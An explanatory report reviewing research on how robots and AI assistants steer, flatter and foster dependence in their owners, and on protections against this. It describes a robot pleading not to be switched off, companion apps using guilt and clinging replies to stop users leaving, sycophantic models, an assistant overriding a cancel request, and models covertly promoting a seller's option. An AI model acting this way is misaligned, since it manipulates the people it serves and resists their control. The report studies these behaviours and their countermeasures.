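Aike Horstmann and colleagues tested an emotional appeal in *Do a Robot's Social Skills and Its Objection Discourage Interactants from Switching the Robot off?* (2018). Eighty-nine people did some tasks with Nao, a small humanoid robot, and were then free to switch it off. Nao begged about half of them not to and said it was afraid. Of the 43 people who heard this, 13 left it on. The other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people who heard no objection.

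Nao had chatted in a friendly way with some people and behaved like a plain machine with others. People hesitated longest when the machine-like robot objected, perhaps because they didn't expect it to. That surprise may wear off after the first evening. The experiment also didn't test whether a face and arms helped, since nobody heard the same plea from a speaker.

Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* describes related work by Marieke Wieringa at Radboud University in the Netherlands. She asked people to shake a robot violently, and they were more likely to feel guilty if it made pitiful crying sounds or enlarged its eyes. A provider that wanted owners to keep a robot switched on could use small speakers to make them feel guilty, though guilt doesn't necessarily lead to compliance.

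People can treat robots much less kindly outside the laboratory. *Too good to be true* (2024) reports an experiment in which a robot or a human offered people gifts. Twenty-one people stole cookies from the robot, and nobody stole from the human. Nine touched the robot uninvited, and eight of those pressed its power button repeatedly. The robot, another Nao, told them, "Do not touch me." Two people walked away, but most of the rest were amused and carried on until the experimenters stepped in. Volunteers in a laboratory know that a researcher will see how they treat the robot, while a passer-by has less reason to care. An owner alone at home may be more like the passer-by in this respect, although he paid for his robot and perhaps likes it.

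In *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction* (2018), Alexander Aroyo and colleagues studied whether a humanoid robot could use social engineering, which is the use of deception or rapport to get people to give away information or access. During a treasure hunt, the robot asked participants personal questions, gave them hints about where to look, and later suggested that they gamble their winnings for a chance to double them. Participants disclosed sensitive information, came to rely on the hints, and took the gamble.

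The robot offered correct help before it made the risky suggestion, so it may have earned some trust. But a treasure hunt makes gambling seem like part of the fun, and the money came from the researchers. No comparison group got the same offer from a speaker or a human, so the study can show little about what the robot's body contributed. The result still justifies testing household robots on requests for private information as well as on purchases.

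### Where robots had little influence

*Persuasive Robots Should Avoid Authority* (2021), by Saunderson and his colleague Goldie Nejat, reports that a robot that presented itself as a peer influenced people's answers in a set of tasks more than one in the role of an authority. This is evidence against authority as the explanation for the obedience in the experiments above. But the study involved only 32 people, and its tasks had definite answers, so the result might not hold for a robot that gives orders about chores.

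In *Step Aside!* (2022), Franziska Babel and colleagues tested whether people would comply with a robot whose household task conflicted with their own. The 57 participants met the robot in a virtual-reality home, where it combined polite appeals, explanations of the benefit and commands in different sequences. Participants initially found strategies that included a command less polite and less trustworthy, but compliance didn't differ detectably between strategies. With so many strategies and so few participants, the study could have detected only a large difference. The chores were also virtual, so participants had no real housework at stake.

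*Too good to be true* found that people reject free gifts from robots because they infer bad intentions. This is encouraging for owners, who may also ask who benefits when a household robot offers a "free" trial subscription. However, the people in the study encountered a stranger's robot in public, and owners might be less suspicious of one that has been in the house for a year.

In Washburn and colleagues' own experiment, students in a university library followed a delivery robot that stopped in front of an emergency exit, and nobody opened the door. The robot only beeped and nudged the door, and all three students who saw the nudge thought it was malfunctioning. In a separate trial at another door, people didn't understand that the robot needed to go through until it said, "please open the door for me." The library result therefore mostly shows that people don't guess at a strange request,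 and it is not strong evidence that they would resist one.

The findings about the students' attention are more interesting than those about their obedience. On another route, the robot stopped next to an emergency exit, and the researchers later asked who had noticed the exit. When the robot used only sounds, 6 of 14 individuals or groups had noticed it, compared with none of 6 when the robot spoke. With such small numbers, the difference could be due to chance, but the idea that a robot's speech distracts people deserves a proper test. A robot that talks and moves while its owner is choosing coffee may leave him with less attention for the price.

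Washburn and colleagues also suggest why experiments may exaggerate obedience. People who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a bigger one afterwards, and every participant has already agreed to take part. Owners have made a comparable commitment by buying the robot and setting it up, so the laboratory may not differ from the home in this respect.

Children may need separate tests. Digital Trends describes a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment in which children yielded to peer pressure from robots that gave answers about the lengths of lines. The 2018 paper on the experiment, by Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues, is titled *Children Conform, Adults Resist*. A provider that tests its robot only on adult account-holders would miss any effect on children in the household.

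### Influence the owner may want

A robot can also influence people for their own benefit. *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (Xu, van der Horst and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a robot could get people off a sofa. The robot, Misty, is 36 centimetres tall with big eyes and a childlike voice. It played a guessing game with each of 135 people for about ten minutes, then said it needed five minutes to prepare a questionnaire and urged them to walk around in the meantime.

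For half of them, Misty appealed to its relationship with them, saying for example that it would be happy if they stood up. For the rest, it cited research on the health benefits of active breaks. An experimenter secretly controlled everything it did.

| Response during the break | Appeal to the relationship | Health facts |
|---|---|---|
| Average time active, out of 307 seconds | 207 seconds | 164 seconds |
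| Active for the whole break | 25 of 68 people | 12 of 67 people |
| Never stood up | 4 of 68 people | 7 of 67 people |

The emotional appeal kept people moving for 43 seconds longer, though it didn't clearly affect whether they stood up. People rated both approaches as socially appropriate and saw little threat to their freedom in either, on a scale that included the statement "The robot tried to manipulate me". In the first group, Misty gave no health research and told people it cared about their well-being while following a script. On Noggle's account, this could reasonably count as manipulation, like a robot's plea not to be switched off, even though the exercise is good for people.

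Misty looked slightly concerned when it made the emotional appeal and neutral when it gave health facts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the facial expression. In an earlier study by Xu and colleagues, people only watched videos of a robot, and the emotional appeals were less effective than health facts at making them intend to move. The robot's physical presence could explain the different results, but so could any of three other differences between the studies. The video viewers compared several appeals, had only imagined sitting for a long time, and reported their intentions instead of getting up.

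The influence also faded. Sixty-six people took part in the first round and returned a week later for a similar game. Average activity fell from 223 to 165 seconds with the emotional appeal and from 174 to 115 with health facts. The number who never stood up rose from 5 to 18. Xu and colleagues suggest that the novelty had worn off or that people felt less need to be polite. An estimate of a robot's influence based on a first meeting is probably too high for the second week, at least if the robot keeps saying much the same thing.

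Robots have also encouraged people to save energy. In *A Persuasive Robot to Stimulate Energy Conservation* (2014), Jaap Ham and Cees Midden had people choose settings on a simulated washing machine while a cat-like robot commented on their consumption. The robot's social feedback had more effect than factual feedback, and disapproval worked better than praise. Such feedback is useful to an owner who wants lower bills, but also to a provider that wants to sell the owner more expensive detergent.

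The longest of these trials, reported in *Robots at Home* (2008), took place in people's homes. Cory Kidd and Cynthia Breazeal gave 45 people who were trying to lose weight one of three aids for recording what they ate and how much they exercised: a small robot that talked with them, a computer with the same software, or a paper log. People kept records for about 51 days on average with the robot, 36 with the computer and 27 with paper. Since the robot and the computer gave similar advice, this is unusually direct evidence that a body can add something in daily life. But the trial measured how long people persisted with a goal they had chosen, and they knew what the robot was for.

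If a robot's medicine reminder conflicts with its owner's memory, the owner may be right. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) reports that when a family healthcare robot contradicted someone's memory, participants were more likely to follow the robot, and most often assumed that the person had misremembered. Many were still likely to follow it when they suspected a malfunction or interference by a third party. Explaining more about how the robot worked didn't remove this tendency.

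Trusting the robot can be reasonable, since a dispenser that logs each pill may well be more reliable than an owner's memory of taking it. But wrongly trusting the robot and wrongly doubting it have different consequences. Salem and colleagues give the example of a person with dementia who takes the same dose again each time a malfunctioning robot repeats its reminder. A tester should therefore include cases in which the robot is wrong, and count how many people check the pill box before they act.

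### Robots that speak through language models

Nearly all the robots in these experiments followed scripts or had a human operator. A robot that runs on a language model can answer objections, so it might influence people through conversation as well as through any effect of its physical presence. These effects might overlap, so a tester can't estimate their combined size by adding the results of separate experiments.

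*Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots* (Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for such robots and the results of trying it on 12 people. The researchers connected Pepper, a humanoid robot with expressive arms, to GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI. Each person divided 100 Swiss francs among three invented charities, 20 school lessons among five subjects and 400 grams of food among five kinds of ingredient. Pepper then argued for whichever option the person had given the least, and the person divided everything again.

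Having Pepper argue for the charity each person gave least to is clever, because the robot then always pushes against that person's preference. But someone who gave a charity only 5 francs can hardly give it less, so the amount might rise on a second attempt even if Pepper had said nothing. A full experiment would need one group that divides the money twice without hearing any argument, and another that hears the argument from a loudspeaker.

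Vonschallen and colleagues say that 12 people are too few for statistical conclusions. In interviews, participants liked polite, reasoned suggestions and expressive gestures, but wanted arguments better tailored to them. Personal facts also made the difference in the investment experiment by Rahman and colleagues. Pepper had other limitations that a commercial robot may not share: it paused for about three seconds before replying, couldn't listen while it spoke, and sometimes misheard people. The team collected the data in 2024, so a robot could argue more fluently now than Pepper did in the pilot.

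The same paper cites work by Kim and colleagues in which robots with language models engaged people better than voice or text alone. Engagement could help a robot persuade, but it could also mean only that people enjoyed watching the robot's gestures. Vonschallen and colleagues found no earlier study that measured whether people changed their decisions to comply with such a robot.

### Isolating the body at home

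A provider could run the missing comparison by randomly assigning owners who agree to take part to one of three versions of the same assistant. In the first, the robot comes over, faces the owner and makes a suggestion with its usual gestures and expressions. In the second, it makes the same suggestion in the same voice from its charging dock without moving. In the third, the suggestion comes from a smart speaker while the robot stays in another room. Comparing the first two versions would show what movement and expression add, and comparing the last two would show what a motionless robot adds to a voice.

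The suggestions have to be identical on all three devices, which is harder with a language model than with a script. The simplest solution is to generate each suggestion once and play the same recording on every device. This leaves out back-and-forth conversation, so researchers could run a second test in which the model replies freely, then compare the transcripts.

Such a test needs far more people than most robot experiments have had. A tester would need about 120 people in each group to detect a rise in compliance from 50 per cent with a speaker to 67.5 per cent (the share who poured the orange juice) with a robot. The test should also run for at least a month, with separate results for each week. If the robot's advantage is large in the first week and gone by the fourth, it came mostly from novelty.

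An owner can get a rough idea on his own of how the robot's physical presence affects him by tossing a coin each time he wants advice on a small purchase. The toss decides whether he asks the robot or the same provider's assistant on a phone or speaker, and he notes whether he follows the advice. After 30 or 40 purchases, a large difference in how often he followed each one's advice would give him a reason to make the next few decisions out of the robot's sight. He could conclude very little from a small difference.

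Kidd and Breazeal's participants lived with their robot for weeks, but the robot openly helped them pursue their own goal. None of the experiments described here tested a robot that pursued its provider's hidden aim in owners' homes for months, so we can only guess how much a body would add to that kind of steering. The orange juice result is a reason to expect a large effect, but the fading compliance in Xu and colleagues' second session is an equally good reason to expect a small one.

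## Tracking dependence over weeks and months

People obeyed Xu and colleagues' robot less in the second week than in the first. Dependence would have the opposite effect, because an owner who relies slightly more on an assistant each month finds it increasingly hard to overrule. Dependence is practical or emotional reliance that the owner would find hard to give up. It isn't manipulation in itself, since people also depend on their spouses, but it gives the assistant's provider influence over the owner that the provider can use later.

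### Practical dependence, emotional dependence and deference

An owner is practically dependent if he can no longer do a task himself, or would lose too much by switching to another assistant. Examples are the owner who no longer knows what coffee costs and an owner whose lists, reminders and settings exist only in the provider's system. The provider can then raise the subscription price or choose defaults that pay it better, and expect most owners to stay. Losing a skill doesn't always matter. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of navigating by the stars, which few people need now that they have GPS. But the owner needs to know the price of coffee to check whether the assistant is serving him well.

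An assistant's memory can also make it harder for the owner to change course. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) describes assistants that let their accumulated picture of a user override a new instruction. In an experiment with 360 people, one version of the assistant was asked to cancel an arrangement but wrote a letter that only suspended it. Of the people given this letter, 75 per cent sent it, including 11 who said their final intention was to cancel. The others who sent it may have changed their minds. The researcher supplied the shared history, so the experiment doesn't show how often real assistants do this, but such letters would clearly be useful to a provider that sells subscriptions.

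Emotional dependence means the owner is attached to the assistant and would be distressed to lose it, which gives power to the provider, who controls whether he loses it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) says users reported something like grief when the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play feature. An owner who expects to feel that way may pay more to keep the assistant as it is.

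Deference means handing over judgements, such as whether to forgive a brother or change jobs. An owner who defers no longer forms a view that could conflict with the assistant's, so the provider doesn't need to persuade them. Deference is often sensible, as when a patient follows a doctor's advice. But an owner who has often seen the assistant's advice proved right, like some of Jones and colleagues' students, may not notice when that advice starts to serve somebody else's interests.

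An owner may show only one of these. Someone who finds his assistant irritating may still be unable to plan a week's meals without it.

A single session can't show dependence, because dependence is a change in a person over time. To detect it, a tester needs measurements from before the assistant arrived, repeated measurements during use, and preferably a period without it. A tester also can't separate attachment from novelty in one session. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which people rated a warm, sociable model 11 points more engaging than a cold one at the first session, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. A one-day test would have overestimated the warm model's lasting appeal and missed what happened to attachment over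 the following weeks.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues studied a tactic that could lengthen use from one day to the next. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, 11.5 to 23.2 per cent contained a farewell, and long conversations were more likely to have one.

They then tested six companion apps by saying goodbye 200 times on each. The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", but GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation, and after four exchanges the researchers sent a standard line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the authors judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative. On five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies were:

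| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The sixth app, Flourish, evidently let users leave without manipulating them. It is a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation. In the other five apps, the most common manipulative tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, demanded an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. About one manipulative reply in eight described physically holding the user back.

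The audit can't establish why the apps did this. On Character.ai, for example, users create the characters, and some may have made theirs clingy on purpose. De Freitas and colleagues do not determine whether developers' instructions or training produced the replies.

To measure the effect, they had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie replied either neutrally or with one of five manipulative lines from the audit, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate preregistered survey experiment, people read a short exchange in which an invented app gave one of the same replies, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The researchers recruited 1,186 people for this survey and analysed 1,137. The table gives averages from both experiments, and a dagger marks intentions to stop using the app that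 did not differ significantly from those after a neutral reply.

| Reply to the goodbye | Time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to leave the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48† |
| Companion says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Hint at something left to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43† |
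| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |

The paper reports an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, but the starting level was very small, and the most effective line kept people for about 82 extra seconds. Many of those who replied were still trying to leave. In the conversations the researchers read where people sent at least one more message, 75 per cent of people repeated that they were leaving, and 43 per cent answered politely, some reassuring Jessie that it had been good company.

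People who stayed did not report enjoying themselves more. The researchers linked staying after the hint to curiosity. They linked anger to more messages and words but not more time, which suggests that angry people sent a quick rebuke and left. The researchers asked about these feelings after the conversation and did not assign them at random, so these explanations are less certain than the effects on time and messages.

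The hint, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", kept people in the conversation longest and did not make them more inclined to abandon the app. But they rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. A provider that tracked only cancellations would see no reason to remove it.

Neither experiment shows dependence. When De Freitas and colleagues repeated the test with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, so it can work without an established relationship. The participants had said goodbye because the researchers told them to. An owner with a bus to catch may leave anyway, and an owner who hears the same hint every night for a month may stop being curious. No one has yet tested whether repeated farewells like these build a habit.

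### Flattery and the wish to return

Training on users' approval can produce sycophancy, which may bring people back without any pleading. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that eleven language models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also gave the models posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases.

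They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their past with a model that either endorsed or condemned what they had done. Afterwards, the participants answered questions on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Endorsing model minus condemning model (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
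| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Willingness to use the model again | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

People also trusted the endorsing model more and rated its answers more highly. In the other two experiments, which used imagined disputes, the effects on judgement were larger. Neither a friendly tone nor being told that a human had written the response affected people's judgements, although people trusted the response more if they believed a human had written it. Half of the people who got endorsement apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person in the dispute, compared with three quarters of those who got criticism.

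The main weakness is that the researchers compared the flattering model with one told to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so part of the gap may come from unusual harshness instead of flattery. They left out a neutral model because people often took neutral answers as support. Nobody had judged who was at fault in the real quarrels, and some participants may have been right to feel wronged. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in a preprint of the same title that they recruited 1,713 people for the live experiment and screened out 881, mainly to find people with a suitable quarrel to discuss. The result therefore applies to people who could recall a fairly ambiguous dispute.

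The phrase "promotes dependence" in the title overstates the evidence. Each participant had one interaction and then said how likely they were to return, but nobody checked whether they did. Still, these effects together would be bad for a household. An owner who complains to the assistant about his sister may become surer of himself, less inclined to call her, and more eager to talk to the assistant next time.

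### Four weeks with a warm or a cold model

The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to measuring emotional dependence as it develops. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the same language model and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warm ones joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the person. The researchers created these versions by adjusting the model's internal activity directly, which is harder for a user to override than a written instruction. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could see earlier conversations. Eighty-nine per cent of participants finished the trial.

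Averaged over the month, the warm versions differed from the cold ones as follows:

| Rating on a 0–100 scale | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Relying on it between sessions | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 |

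The researchers assigned people to versions at random, so these differences can't be due to lonelier people choosing the warm model. But the differences overstate what an ordinary assistant's warmth would add, because the researchers compared the warm model with deliberately cold versions rather than a neutral one.

The changes over time are the reason to worry about dependence. People found the warm versions slightly less engaging with each session, a drop of about 3 points over the month, but they grew sadder at the end of conversations. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting separating from liking, a pattern psychologists also study in addiction. People also felt less understood over time, so the relationship wasn't simply improving. After four weeks, those with the warm versions were also more interested in seeking AI companionship in future.

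These effects fall far short of addiction. Sadness rose by just under 2 points a week on average. It also rose with the cold versions, and most of the increase came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose daily access. Some of the sadness may be the ordinary regret people feel at the end of a course or a holiday. The faster rise with the warm versions is harder to explain that way, but it was small and only just statistically significant.

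Liking and attachment both peaked with moderately warm versions, and people reacted against the warmest. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was already somewhat warmer than the unmodified version. A provider that tuned an assistant to please people in the first week could therefore unintentionally reach roughly the level of warmth that produces the most attachment.

Conversation topic affected reliance more than warmth did. People assigned to discuss personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those assigned to politics, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. But they rated their conversations as less helpful. Memory of earlier conversations made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model, although the result may differ for an assistant that acts on what it remembers.

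### Heavy use, loneliness and benefits

In another four-week randomised trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive one. They also assigned them to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce emotional dependence. The voice versions at first seemed better than text for both outcomes, but the advantage shrank among people who used them a lot.

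The best-known finding is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. This is a correlation, because the researchers randomised the voice and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk. The claim that voice lost its advantage among heavy users has the same weakness, since it also compares people who chose how much to use the chatbot.

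Lonely people may seek out assistants, so the correlation between loneliness and heavy use doesn't prove that use causes harm. The effect could also run both ways, with loneliness leading to use and use leaving less time for friends. To find out whether use adds to loneliness, researchers would have to randomise the amount of use, for example by giving some people a daily limit. Self-selection doesn't explain the effect of warmth on attachment, because Kirk and colleagues randomised warmth.

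A third of the participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the year before it began, most of them through general assistants such as ChatGPT. Only 5 per cent had used a product designed for companionship. An owner who bought an assistant for timers and shopping may therefore end up confiding in it.

De Freitas and colleagues cite an earlier study of their own in which people talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for one week. The companions reduced loneliness, apparently because people felt heard. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health after four weeks. They compared daily users with a group of 1,506 people who had one conversation and a follow-up a month later; 87 per cent of that group finished the study. Sharma and colleagues cite another randomised trial, by Luettgau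 and colleagues, that also found no discernible lasting benefit to well-being.

These results are compatible if a conversation relieves loneliness for an evening but has little effect by the end of the month. An evening's relief still matters to a housebound owner. The lack of an average benefit in a broad sample of British adults also doesn't rule out a benefit to the few who have nobody else to talk to. Long use can be good in itself, as it was for the people who kept their diet records longer with Kidd and Breazeal's robot.

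### Distorted beliefs and outsourced decisions in 1.5 million conversations

Deference is harder to study in a trial, because people seldom bring their most serious decisions to a researcher's chatbot. Sharma and colleagues looked for it in 1.5 million real conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer service of the AI company Anthropic. Language models rated each relevant conversation for three risks: that the assistant might distort the user's beliefs, that users might hand over moral judgements to it, and that they might let it make decisions or take actions that depended on their own values.

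Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations. Typically the assistant agreed emphatically with a user's claims, for example that relatives and officials were conspiring against him. Severe cases of the other two risks occurred in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations. When moderate cases are included, about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, the kind a household companion might have, involved at least one of the three risks, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development.

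In one group of conversations, users asked an AI assistant what to write to romantic interests and received complete messages, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait. Some users sent such messages and regretted it, saying "it wasn't me".

These rates mostly measure potential harm. The raters could see that a user asked for a verdict and got one, but not what he believed a month later or what he would have decided alone. Signs of actual harm were rarer. Users appeared to have adopted and acted on false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and to have taken actions at odds with their own values in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, since a user who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the assistant. The study also counted conversations, not people, so it can't show how many users were affected or whether any of them were becoming more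 deferential.

Users tended to like the conversations that the raters flagged. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, even when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, probably because those signs often included regret. The people who leave ratings aren't typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. But the finding is consistent with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues and is another reason to distrust satisfaction scores.

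Flagged cases became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had changed, the users had changed, or people had become more willing to confide.

Anthropic was studying its own product, and one of its models did the rating. Outsiders can't check the conversations because they are private. The model's ratings came within one step of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-step scale. On the other hand, the results are unflattering to the company, two of the four authors work elsewhere, and the team published its rating instructions so others can apply them. Another provider's figures could be quite different, especially for a product sold as a companion.

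### What to record over time

An owner, or a relative with his agreement, can keep a simple record. It should start at least two weeks before the assistant arrives, to provide a baseline. An owner who already has an assistant can start with a two-week break from it, though he may already have lost some skills.

| Record | How | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Minutes a week, and whether owner or assistant started each conversation | Use rises while he is less often glad of it |
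| Failed attempts to stop | Breaks he planned and breaks he took, plus minutes between goodbye and leaving | Planned breaks keep failing |
| Unaided performance | The same task each month without help, such as pricing ten groceries or planning three dinners | He does worse than at the start |
| Contact with other people | Visits, calls and meals with others each week | Contact falls as use rises |
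| Deference | His own view, written down before he asks | He no longer has a view to write down |

None of these signs proves that the assistant is responsible. An owner may see fewer friends because he is ill, and an illness would also keep him at home with the assistant. A planned week without it gives better evidence, particularly if he picks the week at random instead of waiting until he feels ready. He should first export his data and arrange another way to get medicine reminders and anything else he can't safely miss. Sleeping badly and missing the conversation suggests emotional dependence. If he is cheerful but can't find his shopping list, the dependence is practical, and a written copy may be enough to fix it.

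A provider can do much better by randomly giving half of a group of willing customers the assistant now and the rest in three months. The second group serves as a control, including for seasonal changes in how often people see their friends. To detect a fall from 60 to 50 per cent in the share of owners who see a friend each week, the provider would need about 385 people in each group, or about 430 if 11 per cent drop out, as in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. It should also contact the people who drop out, because the average for those who remain will be misleading if the most dependent owners stop answering questionnaires or the most annoyed ones return the device.

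## Choosing protections and checking that they work

An owner who finds that his assistant is steering him can return it, but he may prefer to keep the useful features and restrict the others. The right protection depends on how the assistant influences him. For example, a spending cap can limit what the assistant orders while he is asleep, but it won't stop the assistant from flattering him.

### What each protection costs

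The times in this table are rough estimates. The last column gives the evidence that each protection changes what people believe or do when an AI system steers them.

| Route | Protection | Cost to the owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | Confirmation before each purchase | 15 seconds an order | No direct test |
| Defaults | Spending limit | A few minutes once, and the odd blocked order | No direct test |
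| Defaults | Review of standing orders and settings | Half an hour every three months | No direct test |
| Persuasion | Disclosure of who pays | Almost nothing | Tested, no clear effect on purchases |
| Persuasion | Warnings during the conversation | Interruptions, false alarms and another program reading every message | Tested, promising |
| Persuasion | Second assistant with no stake in the sale | Two minutes a decision, perhaps a second subscription | Indirect |
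| Persuasion | Outside feedback on accuracy | Ten minutes of checking a week | Tested on students, large effect |
| Dependence | Limits on emotional appeals | Perhaps a duller companion | Tested for a single goodbye |
| Dependence | Easy exit | Nothing | Tested for a single goodbye |
| Dependence | Portable data | Ten minutes a month to export a copy | No direct test |

Confirming 20 orders a month takes about five minutes. Whether it helps depends on what the assistant asks. People in the experiments on defaults could also refuse, and many kept the default anyway, so owners will mostly say yes to "Shall I order your usual?" A better confirmation states the total price, any commission and one alternative.

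A spending limit works even if the owner doesn't notice the steering. If he normally spends $45 a month through the assistant and sets a limit of $60, steering can add at most $15 to his bill, though he may still get poor value for the first $45. The limit is safer on a prepaid card than in the assistant's settings, because the provider can change those settings in an update. A review catches charges that fit within the limit, such as a small subscription that renews every month.

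Some indirect evidence supports asking a second assistant. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on up to 540 everyday decisions with two options each. When the models had no sales goal, they clearly preferred one option in about 96 per cent of cases. One model, for example, recommended a $420 refund over a $150 travel voucher in all 20 attempts. When the airline instructed it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher to a customer who had said that money was extremely tight, and gave the tight budget as the reason. A second assistant without those instructions would probably have recommended the refund. The owner should ask for its recommendation without mentioning the first one. Two assistants can agree and still be wrong, but if they disagree, the owner knows to look into that decision.

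Providers control most of the protections against dependence. Flourish, one of the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested, did not use emotional manipulation when users said goodbye, so other providers could avoid it too. Exporting data protects an owner only if another assistant can use it.

### AI Watchdog, a warning during the conversation

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) measured both whether people noticed manipulation and whether they resisted it. The researchers asked 150 Americans to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. In ten of its 28 replies, the chatbot followed instructions to use a dark pattern: hollow flattery, favouring one brand, claiming human experiences, slipping in a topic nobody had raised, or encouraging something risky. People made a choice after each of these ten replies, so the researchers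 could count how often they went along. They could also flag any message that they thought contained a dark pattern.

A separate language model checked each exchange for dark patterns, and an animated dog beside the chat barked when the model detected one. The dog's message named the suspected pattern and asked the person to reconsider. One group could dismiss the message, while another had to write a reply before continuing. Two other groups were briefed on the five patterns beforehand but had no dog, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. Each group had 30 people.

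| Group | Manipulative messages flagged | Steered choices accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

The dismissable warning was the only protection with a statistically significant effect. It reduced acceptance by 18 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 8 to 28 points, calculated from the reported spread. The clearest example for a household is the choice between two real Paris hotels. Half of the unprotected group chose the more expensive, lower-rated hotel, which the chatbot had praised, compared with 13 per cent of the group given this warning.

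The experiment doesn't show that the other protections failed. The briefings reduced acceptance by about 12 points. In groups of 30, that reduction could be chance, but so could the 6-point gap between the briefings and the dismissable warning. Poonsiriwong and colleagues predicted that making people write a reply would work best. It did worse than the plain warning, though that difference could also be chance.

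Across all groups, 80 per cent of people flagged none of the ten manipulative messages, and no protection changed this significantly. Flags probably understate how much people noticed in the two groups with warnings, since there was little point in flagging a message the dog had already barked at. But when asked afterwards, people who got the dismissable warning did not report a greater presence of dark patterns than the unprotected group did.

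Nobody had to pay for the hotel, so people had little reason to check the ratings. The researchers also counted unanswered choices as refusals, and 18 per cent of choices went unanswered at the last manipulative message in each task. The acceptance figures cover only steered choices, so they don't measure whether the warnings put people off good suggestions too.

### DISARM, a display of tactics and motives

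The DISARM experiment by Smith and colleagues measured beliefs rather than choices. Each of 488 Americans picked a topic they felt unsure about, such as managing money, and exchanged seven to ten messages with an AI adviser. The adviser had a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging the person towards high-risk financial decisions.

About half of the participants used the DISARM display. After the adviser's third reply, they saw a notice that the adviser could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply showed the kind of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social). Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant words and showed the name of the tactic and the motive it might serve. A summary styled like a nutrition label counted the tactics used so far. An earlier version had kept all the details in a panel beside the chat, but the 12 people who tried it found the panel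 overwhelming and rarely used it.

On a scale from 0 to 100, people without the display moved 15.3 points towards the belief the adviser was promoting, and people with it moved 3.3. Adjusted for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (interval 7.9 to 16.3). Both groups grew more confident in whatever they now believed, by about the same amount.

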